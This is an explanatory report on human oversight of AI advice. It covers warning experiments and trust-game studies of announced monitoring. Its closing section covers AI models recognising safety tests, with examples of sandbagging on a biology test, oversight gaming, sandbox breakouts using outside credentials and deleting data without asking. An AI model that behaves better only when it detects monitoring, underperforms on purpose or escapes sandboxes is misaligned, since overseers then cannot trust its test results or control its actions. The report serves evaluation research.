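The first experiment, with 175 students, used a specific warning. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people, used a general warning that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment also included people who received no advice from the AI.

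| Experiment | What participants were told | Errors on the AI's problem pictures, AI on | Errors on such pictures, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Second | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
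| Third | General warning, but no AI advice | 4% | 6% |

The "20% wrong" group made fewer than half as many of these errors as the group told nothing. The difference was clear only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures, by which time the group told nothing had begun to follow the AI more. Vicente and Matute recommend stating an error rate instead of an accuracy rate, but the difference between the group told an error rate and the group told an accuracy rate could be due to chance. The differences among all three groups once the AI was off could also be due to chance.

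The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. Across the two experiments the benefit was modest, with warned participants making the AI's mistake on about 24% of the problem pictures and unwarned participants on about 32%.

Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning also reduced the bias people carried over. After the AI was off, only the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had worked alone. But the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, and its 15% error rate was about halfway between those of the other two groups. The second experiment is better evidence for this benefit. A warning did not clearly stop people in any of the experiments from leaning the AI's way on new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

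In the third experiment, people using the AI got about 6% of the 60 pictures wrong, whether or not they had read the warning, while people working alone got about 3% wrong. The AI seemed to help with one mixture that people found harder, where those working alone got 13% wrong and the two assisted groups got 5% and 3% wrong. But this help was outweighed by the harm it did on the pictures it got wrong. An organisation might still use AI for such an easy task so that staff can make more decisions in less time, or so that it can employ fewer of them.

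Participants followed the AI even though most of them knew it made mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80% of each assisted group said they had noticed errors. They estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, but knowing the rate didn't tell them which pictures the AI had got wrong. Trust in medical AI was nearly the same with the warning (6.24 out of 9) as without it (6.31).

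### Staying sceptical while the advice gets worse

Peters and Scharlau, at Paderborn University in Germany, tested whether telling people to be sceptical would help them check an AI's advice. Some of the 131 participants sorted geometric shapes into two types using rules they had to learn, while the others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. Everyone worked alone in the first session, then received advice from a supposed AI in a second session at least a day later. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks, before returning to 90%.

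Everyone read beforehand that the AI was good at the task but could make errors. The researchers encouraged the neutral group to use its advice. They told the sceptical group that some errors could be obvious to humans and that intuition was a useful guide to the rest. They also advised this group to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The main measure was *d*′ ("d-prime"), which shows how well someone tells two categories apart. For the pictures, let *H* be the share of fake pictures that a person calls fake, and *F* the share of real pictures that the person wrongly calls fake. Then

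*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A person who calls every picture fake shows no ability to tell them apart and scores 0. Someone who calls 84% of the fakes and 16% of the real pictures fake scores about 2.

Participants scored an average of 0.95 when they worked alone. With the AI, the neutral group improved by 0.89 and the sceptical group by 0.85. Wrong advice lowered scores to 0.68 below the unaided level in the neutral group and 0.64 below it in the sceptical group, but this difference between the groups could be due to chance. When the advice was right, the sceptical group gained slightly less from it. The instruction did not clearly help people detect bad advice, and it may have reduced the benefit they got from good advice. Only one of the study's four versions, which used shapes in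 the laboratory, showed the improvement that Peters and Scharlau had expected.

When the advice got worse, trust fell and distrust rose in both groups, but only after accuracy had dropped below 75%. Neither trust nor distrust went back to its earlier level when the advice improved. Performance did recover, with *d*′ falling to about 1.3 or 1.4 during the bad period and then returning to 2.0. Participants said they trusted the AI less but seem to have used its advice much as they had at the start.

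### Less trust or better judgement

A warning can make people accept less advice, right or wrong, or it can help them pick out the wrong advice. About 80% of the advice in the Paderborn study was right, so the table shows what would happen with 800 right and 200 wrong recommendations. The first two rows use the rates at which participants accepted right and wrong advice, and the last two are invented. Every question had two possible answers, so anyone who rejected wrong advice got the right answer.

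| Group | Right advice accepted (of 800) | Wrong advice accepted (of 200) | Right final answers (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral instruction | 687 | 92 | 795 |
| Sceptical instruction | 681 | 88 | 793 |
| Invented: accepts a fifth less of all advice | 550 | 74 | 676 |
| Invented: accepts half as much wrong advice | 687 | 46 | 841 |

Compared with the neutral group, people in the third row avoid 18 more of the AI's errors but reject 137 more of its right answers. Those in the fourth row avoid 46 more errors without rejecting any more right answers. Both accept less advice than the neutral group, so a researcher who counted only how often people followed the AI could mistake the harmful change for an improvement. The two real groups hardly differed from each other. Both did slightly worse than someone who accepted all the advice, who would get 800 right, because they rejected too much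 good advice along with the bad.

Participants who trusted the AI more tended to gain more from its right advice and lose more from its wrong advice. Lowering their trust alone would probably reduce both the gains and the losses.

Like the clinic's leaflet, a general warning can't identify the bad recommendations. It can still help by making people look harder, if they can recognise the right answer when they look. People could do this with the tissue pictures because the answer was visible in them. The Paderborn participants often couldn't, since their *d*′ of 0.95 corresponds to about 68% right answers for someone who favours neither category. This may be why warnings helped in the first two tissue experiments but not in Paderborn, although it doesn't explain why the same warning did so little in the third tissue experiment.

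Timing may also matter. Participants in both studies read their warning once, at the start. Peters and Scharlau cite another study in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did reduce over-reliance. But Kelley and colleagues advise against repeating vague warnings to regular users, who already know that AI makes mistakes and may dislike the reminder. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) also found disclaimers ineffective, but it relied on ratings by 52 people and did not measure whether those people had read the disclaimers.

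AI-written help with checking a particular answer can backfire. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a document. They worked more efficiently when they had either relevant passages or an AI-written explanation than when they had only the whole document. But the explanations also made them rely more on the answers and made them worse at spotting wrong ones.

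### Checkpoints that need only a click

Software can also require people to approve the AI's work before they continue. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such system, CoSLR, for systematic literature reviews, in which researchers search for and summarise all the relevant studies on a question. The user has to approve the search strategy, choose the papers, and validate the final report before exporting it.

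Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried the system for about 15 minutes, then rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking", from 1 to 5. Twenty-two answered 4 or 5, 22 answered 3, and 19 answered 1 or 2. Islam and colleagues take the 22 high ratings to mean that about a third of participants would accept the system's summaries unchecked, although its design depends on people checking them.

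The question measured trust, and someone who answered 4 might still check a report that would carry their name. Nobody completed a full review, so the study does not show how many people would have let an error through. It also had no version without checkpoints for comparison. The checkpoints may have made people more careful, or may have reassured them, much as certification slightly lowered users' vigilance in the bacteria experiment.

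A user can pass each of CoSLR's checkpoints with a single confirmation, which shows only that she reached that step. Islam and colleagues suggest requiring more from the user where an error would do the most damage, such as opening a cited paper or checking particular claims against it before finishing a report. They cite earlier research in which forcing people to think reduced over-reliance, but people found this less useful than a quicker interface. Some of CoSLR's users nevertheless asked for clearer checkpoints and better links between the summaries and the papers.

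### How often users question a chatbot

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied what people did after reading a chatbot's answer in real conversations rather than experiments. The conversations came from two collections, one that users had shared publicly and one from people who had agreed to contribute their chats. An AI model classified each user's next message as *checking* if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, *challenging* if the user disputed the answer or proposed a correction, and *accepting* if the user simply carried on.

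People checked or challenged the AI's answer in 28.7% of 368,644 replies to answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. The rate varied widely between conversations. Among conversations with at least five replies to such answers, the most sceptical tenth had rates of about 71% or more. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing.

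This figure leaves out checking that happens outside the chat. Suppose a woman asks for a tax deadline, confirms it on the tax office's website, and returns with another question. Biswas and Lin would count her as accepting the answer. If the website gave a different date, she might come back to dispute the answer, and they would count her as challenging it. Private checks are therefore more likely to show up in the data when the user finds a mistake. If she closed the chat after checking, the answer would not be in the data.

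Self-reports suggest that private checking is common. Kelley and colleagues asked in an open question whether respondents checked AI results, and 75% of the 890 who gave a usable answer said they did at least sometimes. A quarter mentioned comparing them with other sources, such as a search engine. This is consistent with the 28.7%, because someone who checks one answer in twenty can truthfully say that she sometimes checks. People may also exaggerate how careful they are.

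Visible questioning is not always a good check either, because a user who types "Are you sure?" is asking the same system that may have made the mistake. The model's labels were also imperfect. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with 89% of the checking labels, 92% of the challenging labels and only 81% of the accepting labels. Biswas and Lin did not measure how many checks or challenges the model missed.

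Their data also provide some evidence on whether reminders work. When an answer suggested verifying it, the ratio of checking to accepting was 23% higher than after other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 24% higher, after adjusting for factors such as topic and answer length. The reminders may not have caused this, since chatbots may add them to answers that users would have doubted anyway.

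Some people check only when something looks wrong, so they miss plausible errors. In the survey, 11% of those who answered the question about checking said they checked when a result seemed suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Others said checking would defeat the purpose of using AI, which was to save time. Chatbots often make checking harder by leaving users to find the sources themselves. About 32% of the answers in Biswas and Lin's data appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written-out web address. Some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved.

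## Announced monitoring: what observers conclude from good behaviour under watch

Nobody checks every answer, so users and supervisors judge the work they haven't checked by the work they have. This is reasonable if the checked work is typical, but it may not be when monitoring is announced, because whoever is being monitored knows beforehand when somebody will look. For example, a manager who finds a clerk's files in perfect order on inspection day learns how the clerk prepares for inspections, but not necessarily how the clerk keeps files the rest of the time.

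Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang (2018), in *How Monitoring Influences Trust*, studied what people conclude from good behaviour under monitoring, using games played for money. They distinguish *compliance*, which is doing what another party wants when that party can see and retaliate, from *trustworthiness*, which is doing it when that party can't see. (This is narrower than trustworthiness in the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which also covers ability.) A supervisor who always announces her visits sees only compliance, but she needs to know about trustworthiness before she can safely stop visiting.

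### The trust game

Economists measure trust with a game for two players. The *trustor* receives some money and can pass any part of it to the *trustee*. The experimenter multiplies this amount, and the trustee decides how much of the larger sum to give back. The players can both gain if he shares it, but he earns most in that round by keeping everything. In a 1995 experiment by Berg and colleagues, trustors started with $10, and the experimenters tripled what they passed. The trustors passed $5.16 on average and got $4.66 back, so they lost about 50 cents on average by trusting a stranger.

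If the same two people play many rounds, even a selfish trustee has a reason to return money, because a trustor who gets nothing back will probably stop passing any. That reason is much weaker in rounds the trustor cannot see, so Schweitzer and colleagues had pairs play repeatedly and let the trustor see only some of the trustee's decisions.

Eighty pairs at an American university took part in the first study. In each round, the trustor received five points, worth 10 cents each, and the researchers quadrupled any she passed to the trustee. If she passed two points, the trustee received eight. If he then returned four, she finished the round with seven points and he finished with four. In a watched round she learned immediately what he had returned, and in an unwatched round she learned it only when the experiment ended.

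The chance that a round was watched was 80% for some pairs and 40% for others. In 43 pairs the monitoring was announced, so both players knew whether a round was watched before they made their decisions. In the other 37 pairs only the trustor knew. Everyone played at least ten rounds, and each further round had an 85% chance of taking place, so no trustee could wait for a known last round and keep everything.

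### Watched and unwatched rounds

When monitoring was announced, trustees cooperated in 88% of the watched rounds and 35% of the unwatched ones. Cooperating meant returning more than the trustor had passed. Of the 42 trustees whose behaviour the researchers could compare, 30 cooperated more often when watched, and only six cooperated in every round, watched or not.

The trustors adjusted much less. They passed money in 94% of the watched rounds and 83% of the unwatched ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 42 trustors, 29 passed something every time. In watched rounds they earned a return of more than 80% on what they passed. In unwatched rounds they lost an average of 8% when monitoring was frequent and 24% when it was infrequent, though both estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small profit.

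The second and third studies, with students in Singapore, used a simpler game. The trustor either kept six Singapore dollars or passed all six, which became 18. The trustee either split the 18 evenly or kept it all. Monitoring was always announced, and each round had a 40% chance of being watched.

| Study and group | Trustee cooperated, watched | Trustee cooperated, unwatched | Trustor passed money, watched | Trustor passed money, unwatched |
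|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, announced monitoring | 88% | 35% | 94% | 83% |
| Second, ordinary game | 82% | 23% | 75% | 57% |
| Second, trustors made forecasts | 86% | 23% | 77% | 54% |
| Third, ordinary game | 85% | 34% | 68% | 47% |
| Third, trustors also saw other pairs | 85% | 26% | 77% | 49% |

In the simpler game, a trustor who passes six dollars avoids an expected loss only if the trustee splits the money at least two-thirds of the time, since the expected return is then 9 × 2/3 = 6 dollars. In unwatched rounds, trustees split it far less often, and trustors lost between $2.19 and $3.44 on average each time they passed.

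Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trustees acted as if they were playing two different games and trustors as if they were playing one. That fits the first study well but exaggerates the findings of the other two. Trustors in Singapore passed 18 to 28 percentage points less often when they couldn't see the result. They still adjusted too little, because the trustees' cooperation fell by 51 to 63 points.

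### What trustors expected

Passing money in an unwatched round isn't necessarily a sign of misplaced trust. The trustee always sees whether the trustor has passed, so she may worry that holding back will offend him and spoil the watched rounds too. She could then pass in the unwatched rounds expecting to lose money, and accept the loss to keep a good partner.

In the second study, the researchers asked 24 trustors to predict the trustee's choice before every round, and paid them 50 cents for each correct prediction. They also asked the trustors what they would have done in the trustee's place. The trustors were wrong in 17% of the watched rounds and 45% of the unwatched ones, where they did only slightly better than chance. In 83% of their errors in unwatched rounds, they expected money and the trustee kept it.

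These figures imply that trustors expected a fair split in a little over half of the unwatched rounds, but trustees offered one in about 23%. The trustors passed money in 54% of those rounds, so they mostly acted on their expectations. They may also have wanted to keep their partners happy, but they clearly overestimated how often trustees would split fairly. However, the forecasts were yes-or-no guesses, and someone who thinks there is a 55% chance of a fair split will guess "yes" even though those odds are too poor to justify passing.

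Thinking about the trustee's position did not help trustors, who passed money in unwatched rounds about as often whether or not they made forecasts. This was true even though both players came from the same group of students, and a trustor in the trustee's role would probably have behaved much like her partner.

Seeing how other people's partners behaved did not make trustors more cautious either. In the third study, 25 trustors saw a table after every round with the decisions of all the pairs in another group. The table showed that trustees shared when watched and mostly kept the money when not. These trustors still passed money in 49% of their own unwatched rounds, compared with 47% among trustors who saw no table. They may have thought their own partner was different because their watched rounds with him had gone well.

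In all three studies, trustors who had seen more good watched rounds passed more in unwatched ones. In the second study, each good round was associated with a 4.3-percentage-point rise in the chance of passing, and each bad round with a 16.7-point fall. At least in the first study, causation could partly run the other way. A trustor who kept her points saw no cooperation in that round, so people who were more trusting to begin with had more good experiences.

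### How much a good watched round is worth

An observer can reasonably become more trusting after seeing good behaviour under watch, because some untrustworthy people misbehave even when watched. But she may still increase her trust by too much or too little. *Bayes' rule*, the formula for revising a probability from evidence, gives the right amount.

Suppose that half of all parties are trustworthy and always cooperate. The other half are strategic, and cooperate 85% of the time when they know they are being watched and 20% of the time when they know they aren't. These rates are invented but close to the trustees' averages in the table. A supervisor with no prior information about a party then sees it cooperate in five watched rounds.

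A trustworthy party would certainly produce that record. A strategic one would produce it with probability 0.85⁵, or about 44%. The probability that the party is trustworthy is therefore

P(trustworthy | five good watched rounds) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.85⁵) ≈ 0.69.

Now suppose that the supervisor forgets that the party knew about the monitoring. She will treat the five rounds as samples of its unwatched behaviour and use 0.20 in place of 0.85:

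0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.20⁵) ≈ 0.9997.

She has seen the same five rounds but now considers the party almost certainly trustworthy, even though the evidence supports odds only slightly better than two to one.

Each good watched round multiplies the odds that the party is trustworthy by 1/0.85, or about 1.18, while a good round in which the party believed it was unwatched would multiply them by 1/0.20, or 5. About ten good watched rounds therefore provide as much evidence as one good round in which the party believed it was unwatched.

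The starting probability also matters. In the first study, only six of 42 trustees, or one in seven, cooperated every time. A supervisor who started from that figure would raise her probability to only 27% after five good watched rounds. Since some strategic parties cooperate even when unwatched, she should put the probability of good behaviour in the next unwatched round at about 42%. If she had started from one half, it would be 75%.

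Bad behaviour under watch is far more informative than good behaviour. In this example, a single bad round proves that the party is strategic, because trustworthy parties never misbehave. Real trustworthy people occasionally misbehave, so a bad round would be weaker evidence in practice, but the trustors in the second study were right to react about four times as strongly to a bad watched round as to a good one.

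### Beliefs after an imagined record

The fourth study by Schweitzer and colleagues lets us compare people's beliefs with this calculation. The researchers described the Singapore game to students and asked them to imagine playing as the trustor. The 117 who understood the rules estimated how likely a partner was to share the money in an unwatched round, first with no history and then after one, two and three watched rounds in which the partner behaved well. Everyone imagined the same record, so more trusting people could not end up with a better one.

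The average estimate was 41% with no history, 39% after one good round, 45% after two and 49% after three. The share who agreed that the partner was "a very trustworthy person in general" rose from 4% after one good round to 15% after three. Schweitzer and colleagues interpret the increases as evidence that people mistake compliance for trustworthiness.

The increases are about the right size, though, if strategic partners behave as in the example. An initial estimate of 41% corresponds to a belief that about 26% of partners are trustworthy, because 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.20 ≈ 0.41. Bayes' rule then gives an estimate of about 49% after three good watched rounds, which matches the students' answers. Those answers were too high mainly because the students' initial estimates were too high. The researchers put the actual rate of sharing in the earlier studies at 35.1%, and they report even lower averages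 for the unwatched rounds in those studies, between 23% and 34%.

The students in the fourth study were reasoning about an imaginary partner, and the repeated questions may have drawn their attention to the difference between watched and unwatched rounds. Trustors who played the game seem to have inferred more from good behaviour under watch. In the second study, the share who expected a fair split in an unwatched round rose from 25% among those who had seen no good watched rounds to 75% among those who had seen the most. People may understand the effect of watching when asked to think about it, but overlook it when a real partner keeps treating them well.

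### Unannounced checks

Under unannounced monitoring, a strategic party doesn't know which rounds the supervisor sees, so it can't reserve its good behaviour for those and has to behave the same way in the rest. The rounds she sees are therefore a fair sample of the ones she doesn't.

Among pairs in the first study with a 40% chance of being watched, trustees told about the monitoring cooperated in 93% of the watched rounds but only 61% of all rounds. A supervisor who took the watched rounds as typical would have overestimated their cooperation by about half. When monitoring was unannounced, trustees cooperated in 71% of all rounds, and a supervisor could have estimated this from the watched rounds without having to work out who was behaving strategically.

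Unannounced checks are also better at distinguishing trustworthy parties from strategic ones. Suppose strategic parties cooperate half the time when they don't know whether anyone is watching. Each round in which a party cooperates then doubles the odds that it is trustworthy. The table shows the resulting probabilities, again starting from one half.

| Good rounds seen | Announced checks | Unannounced checks | Announced checks, but the observer ignores the announcement |
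|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | 62% | 89% | 99% |
| 5 | 69% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 84% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The advantage shrinks as unannounced checks become more common. When the chance of being watched rose to 80%, trustees in the unannounced condition cooperated in 83% of rounds. A strategic party that expects a check almost every time will behave nearly as well as it does under announced monitoring, so its good behaviour will reveal nearly as little about its character. The supervisor gets the behaviour she wants while the checks continue, so this matters mainly if she takes a long run of good results as a reason to stop checking.

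Evidence is mixed on whether observers recognise the greater value of unannounced checks. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Trust but Verify* (Schweitzer and Ho, 2005), 210 people played 15 rounds of a trust game. Those who saw a partner behave well under announced monitoring trusted the partner less than those who saw the same behaviour under unannounced monitoring, as the calculation implies they should. Many participants also anticipated their partner's untrustworthy behaviour, which the trustors in the later studies often failed to do.

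Announced monitoring also reduced trusting and cooperative behaviour overall in the 2005 experiment. In the first study of 2018, announcing the monitoring made no significant difference to total cooperation; it mainly moved good behaviour into the watched rounds. An organisation might still have reasons to announce its checks, such as fairness to staff or the need to have records ready, but it shouldn't use results from announced checks to estimate what happens on other days.

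### When observers gave surveillance the credit

In two older experiments, observers attributed good behaviour to surveillance or a contract and gave the person little credit for it, which is nearly the opposite of misplaced trust.

Lloyd Strickland published the first of these experiments in 1958. Pfeffer's *To Build Trust, Cut Down on Surveillance* describes how each participant supervised two subordinates, neither of whom was a real participant. Strickland randomly chose which subordinate each supervisor would watch more closely. When the supervisors could choose whom to watch during a second task, they chose the same person again. According to Pfeffer, they assumed that this person was less trustworthy, although the only difference was that they had already watched him more closely.

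Schweitzer and colleagues point out that Strickland's supervisors knew both subordinates had produced similar results. The less-watched subordinate had therefore done good work with little supervision, which is evidence of trustworthiness. The other had no chance to provide such evidence. The supervisors could reasonably think better of the first, but the second had done nothing to deserve suspicion. If supervisors respond by watching him even more closely, he may never get the chance to earn their trust.

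Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan used contracts instead of surveillance in their 2002 experiment. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers*, the trustor could keep $8 or pass it to the trustee, which turned it into $24. The trustee could split this evenly or keep $20 and leave the trustor $4. Some trustors learned that their partner had chosen a binding contract for the first two rounds and then rejected one for the next two. Others played all four rounds without contracts.

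All trustors with a contract passed the money, but only about 40% did once the contract was gone. Among those who never had a contract, about 86% passed the money at the start, and their trust did not drop in the third round. Two rounds of good behaviour under contract evidently did little to persuade trustors that their partner would behave well without one. The partner's decision to reject the contract may also have alarmed them, since someone who planned to keep the money would want to be free of the contract. The drop alone therefore can't show how far trustors attributed the earlier cooperation to the contract.

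The Bayes' rule example helps explain why these results differ from those of Schweitzer and colleagues. A binding contract raises a strategic party's probability of cooperating from 0.85 to 1, so the probability that the party is trustworthy stays at 50% even after a hundred good rounds. Trustors who learned nothing from cooperation under contract were therefore right. A monitored party can still misbehave and take the consequences, so its good behaviour is slight evidence that it is trustworthy. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that observers also more readily attribute cooperation to the situation when the other person has no choice.

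Strickland's supervisors could compare two people who differed mainly in how closely they had been watched, which made the watching hard to overlook. The trustors in the later studies had one partner each and learned nothing about his unwatched decisions until the end. Comparison seems to have had a similar effect in the medical experiments, where a clinician's presence mattered more when people could see an alternative without one. But in the third study, a table that let people compare other pairs' decisions in watched and unwatched rounds changed nothing, perhaps because people need to compare the parties they are actually judging.

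Trust does not always fall when people attribute good behaviour to the situation. Robbins (2016) argues that constraints such as rules and sanctions strongly increase trust when people think the other party behaves well because of them. Someone who believes that a contractor does good work only because an inspector comes every week can reasonably rely on him while the inspections continue, but would be wrong to recommend him to a friend who has no inspector.

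### From people to AI systems

None of these experiments involved an AI system, but their results apply directly to the people who oversee one. A dermatologist who reviews an AI system's mole classifications for a clinic is in the trustee's position if the clinic announces when it will check her reviews. She might be careful on those days and hurry on others. The clinic's audit figures would then be excellent but describe only a few days a year. It could learn more by re-examining a random sample of past cases that she could not have predicted.

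The arithmetic also applies to software, even if it has no motives, because it depends only on how often a party behaves well when watched and when not. A developer could write the holiday assistant to rank hotels fairly for auditors' accounts and favour paying hotels for everyone else. A long series of clean audits would then provide almost no evidence about other customers' bookings. Auditors could address this by using accounts that look like those of ordinary customers.

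Some AI models can recognise when they are being tested, which makes it harder to keep a check unannounced. In the trust game, the experimenter controlled what the trustee knew, but a supervisor may believe that her checks on a model are unannounced when they are effectively announced. She should then use a figure of about 0.85 in the calculation, rather than the lower one she thinks applies.

The 85% and 20% figures describe students playing for small sums, and there is no reason to expect the same figures for an AI system. A system might behave equally well whether or not it is being watched, in which case announced monitoring would give an accurate picture of it. But a supervisor can't learn this from watched behaviour alone. She needs evidence from occasions when the system had no sign that anyone was looking, or other grounds for thinking it can't tell when it is being watched.

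The experiments also don't show whether people would misread an AI system's good behaviour as the trustors misread their partners'. People might be more likely to make the mistake with software, because they expect a program to do the same thing every time, or less likely, because the trustors' mistake was partly to see good character in their partners and some people don't think a machine has a character. Researchers could test this directly by repeating the trust game with the same partner decisions and telling some trustors that their partner was an AI system that knew which rounds were watched.

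Announcing monitoring might raise people's opinion of the work but lower their opinion of the worker. Pfeffer describes a "faith in supervision" effect, which he studied with the psychologist Robert Cialdini, in which observers rate work done under a supervisor's control as better than identical work done with less guidance. By contrast, the supervisors Strickland studied thought less of the subordinate they had watched. If both effects hold for AI, a company that says it monitors its system closely could persuade customers that the answers are good and also that the system needs watching. A customer who believed both would have good reason to ask about the answers that nobody monitors.

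Schweitzer and colleagues imposed the monitoring themselves, so no trustor chose to watch her partner. They suspect that choosing to monitor would often signal distrust, provoke resentment and make people behave even more strategically. That concern applies to the dermatologist and other staff. Experiments on people can't settle whether anything similar happens when a company tells an AI model that it is being monitored.

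## Safety reports: telling evaluators that a model knew it was being tested

When a company releases a new AI model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a report on how the model behaved in safety tests. Outside researchers and regulators use these reports to judge models that they can't fully examine on their own. Many recent cards also disclose how often the model recognised that it was being tested. If the model often recognised this, its good results are weaker evidence of safety, just as good results from announced checks were in the Bayes' rule example.

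eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test* describes an early case, from March 2025. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a biology test and let it learn that a high score would have unwelcome consequences for it. In one run the model wrote several wrong answers. It then reasoned that this looked like a test of ethical behaviour and that it should answer correctly whatever happened. An evaluator who saw only the corrected answers might call the model honest, but nobody knows what it would have done if it had believed the threat.

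### How developers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest method is to read what the model writes. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A second model can search this reasoning and count the runs in which the first model mentions that it may be in a test. Researchers call such mentions *verbalised* evaluation awareness, a term that does not imply that the model is conscious.

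OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also counts *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. An example is a model noting that a grader will probably check a certain file, then doing the task as asked. *Oversight gaming* is a narrower category, in which the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. For example, a model might leave a tempting password alone because it has worked out that the testers planted it, so the test no longer shows what the model does with real passwords. OpenAI warns that its monitor can't prove what caused the behaviour, because it has access only to the model's written reasoning.

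Counting such remarks can exaggerate the problem. On real coding tasks from OpenAI staff, models voiced suspicion of a test 0.76% of the time. Counting can also miss many cases, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about a model from early 2026, quotes an example in which Claude Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on Anthropic's measure of verbalised awareness, but further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

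Researchers therefore also look inside the model for patterns of activity that go with a particular idea, such as "this content is fake", and check whether those patterns appear during a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this method found signs that the model internally represented its situation as a possible test, without saying so, in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Researchers also have to interpret what each pattern represents.

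### How often models recognised tests

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, drew wide attention to the subject. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model said it suspected a test or refused to answer in about 13% of an automated auditor's tests. In one, the auditor tried to get the model to agree with a political view, and the model replied that it thought this was a test and would prefer honesty about what was happening. The table lists this figure with others from 2025 and 2026.

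| Model | Where the figure comes from | Runs with signs of recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | One version of Apollo's test for deliberate underperformance | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's automated audits | about 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's main behavioural tests, internal signs | about 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | 9.6% |
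| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's deception tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's deception tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's deception tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |

These rates can't be used to rank the models because they depend so much on the test. GPT-6 Astra's rate was about 10% on tasks copied from real work and about 50% on scenarios that Apollo designed to tempt it. The rates also vary with the version of the model. Forkast reports that Apollo found a rate of 43% in one checkpoint (a saved version) of GPT-5.5, compared with 27.7% in OpenAI's later card.

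Comparisons within one set of tests are more reliable, and most recent ones show an increase in evaluation awareness. Anthropic says verbalised awareness is significantly higher in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports in its card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

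Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, share one underlying model. They voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict, and in a statement quoted in Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* it expects the difficulty to grow.

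The same release shows why the disclosure matters. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Some of that improvement could come from models getting better at spotting traps. But Claude Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, 3.3%, and voiced suspicion less often in Anthropic's tests, so a low rate doesn't seem to require a highly suspicious model.

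### Making tests harder to recognise

Researchers can test whether a model's recognition of tests affects its behaviour by suppressing that recognition. Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5 by damping the internal patterns linked to fake or suspicious content while the model worked, a technique called *activation steering*. The model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but it was still at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that recognition explained only part of the model's improvement.

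Anthropic doubted that the model was trying to fool anyone. It said that noticing a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. It still called the effect a problem, because the model doesn't get that reminder in ordinary use. When Anthropic repeated this kind of experiment on Mythos Preview, the model behaved slightly worse. In Claude Opus 4.7, deception rose more than it had in earlier models.

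Damping an internal pattern, as these experiments do, may disturb other things the model does, so some of the extra misbehaviour could be a side effect. The results are therefore better evidence that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour than of how large the effect is.

Another approach is to build tests that look like ordinary work. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch* reports that GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's older tests with a probability of 99.72%. In a *deployment simulation*, OpenAI takes the conversation from a real past task, removes the last step, and has the new model produce it. Another AI model imitates the replies of any software the new model tries to use. OpenAI says this predicted the risk of most kinds of misbehaviour well, and that the test and real use differed by a factor of ten or more in only one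 case.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran 54,218 such tasks from its own staff. Astra's work contained 34 serious violations, such as deleting stored data without asking, about 53% fewer than the 73 in GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had about 57% fewer when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model wrote that it might be in a test, so the improvement doesn't depend on the runs in which Astra wrote this.

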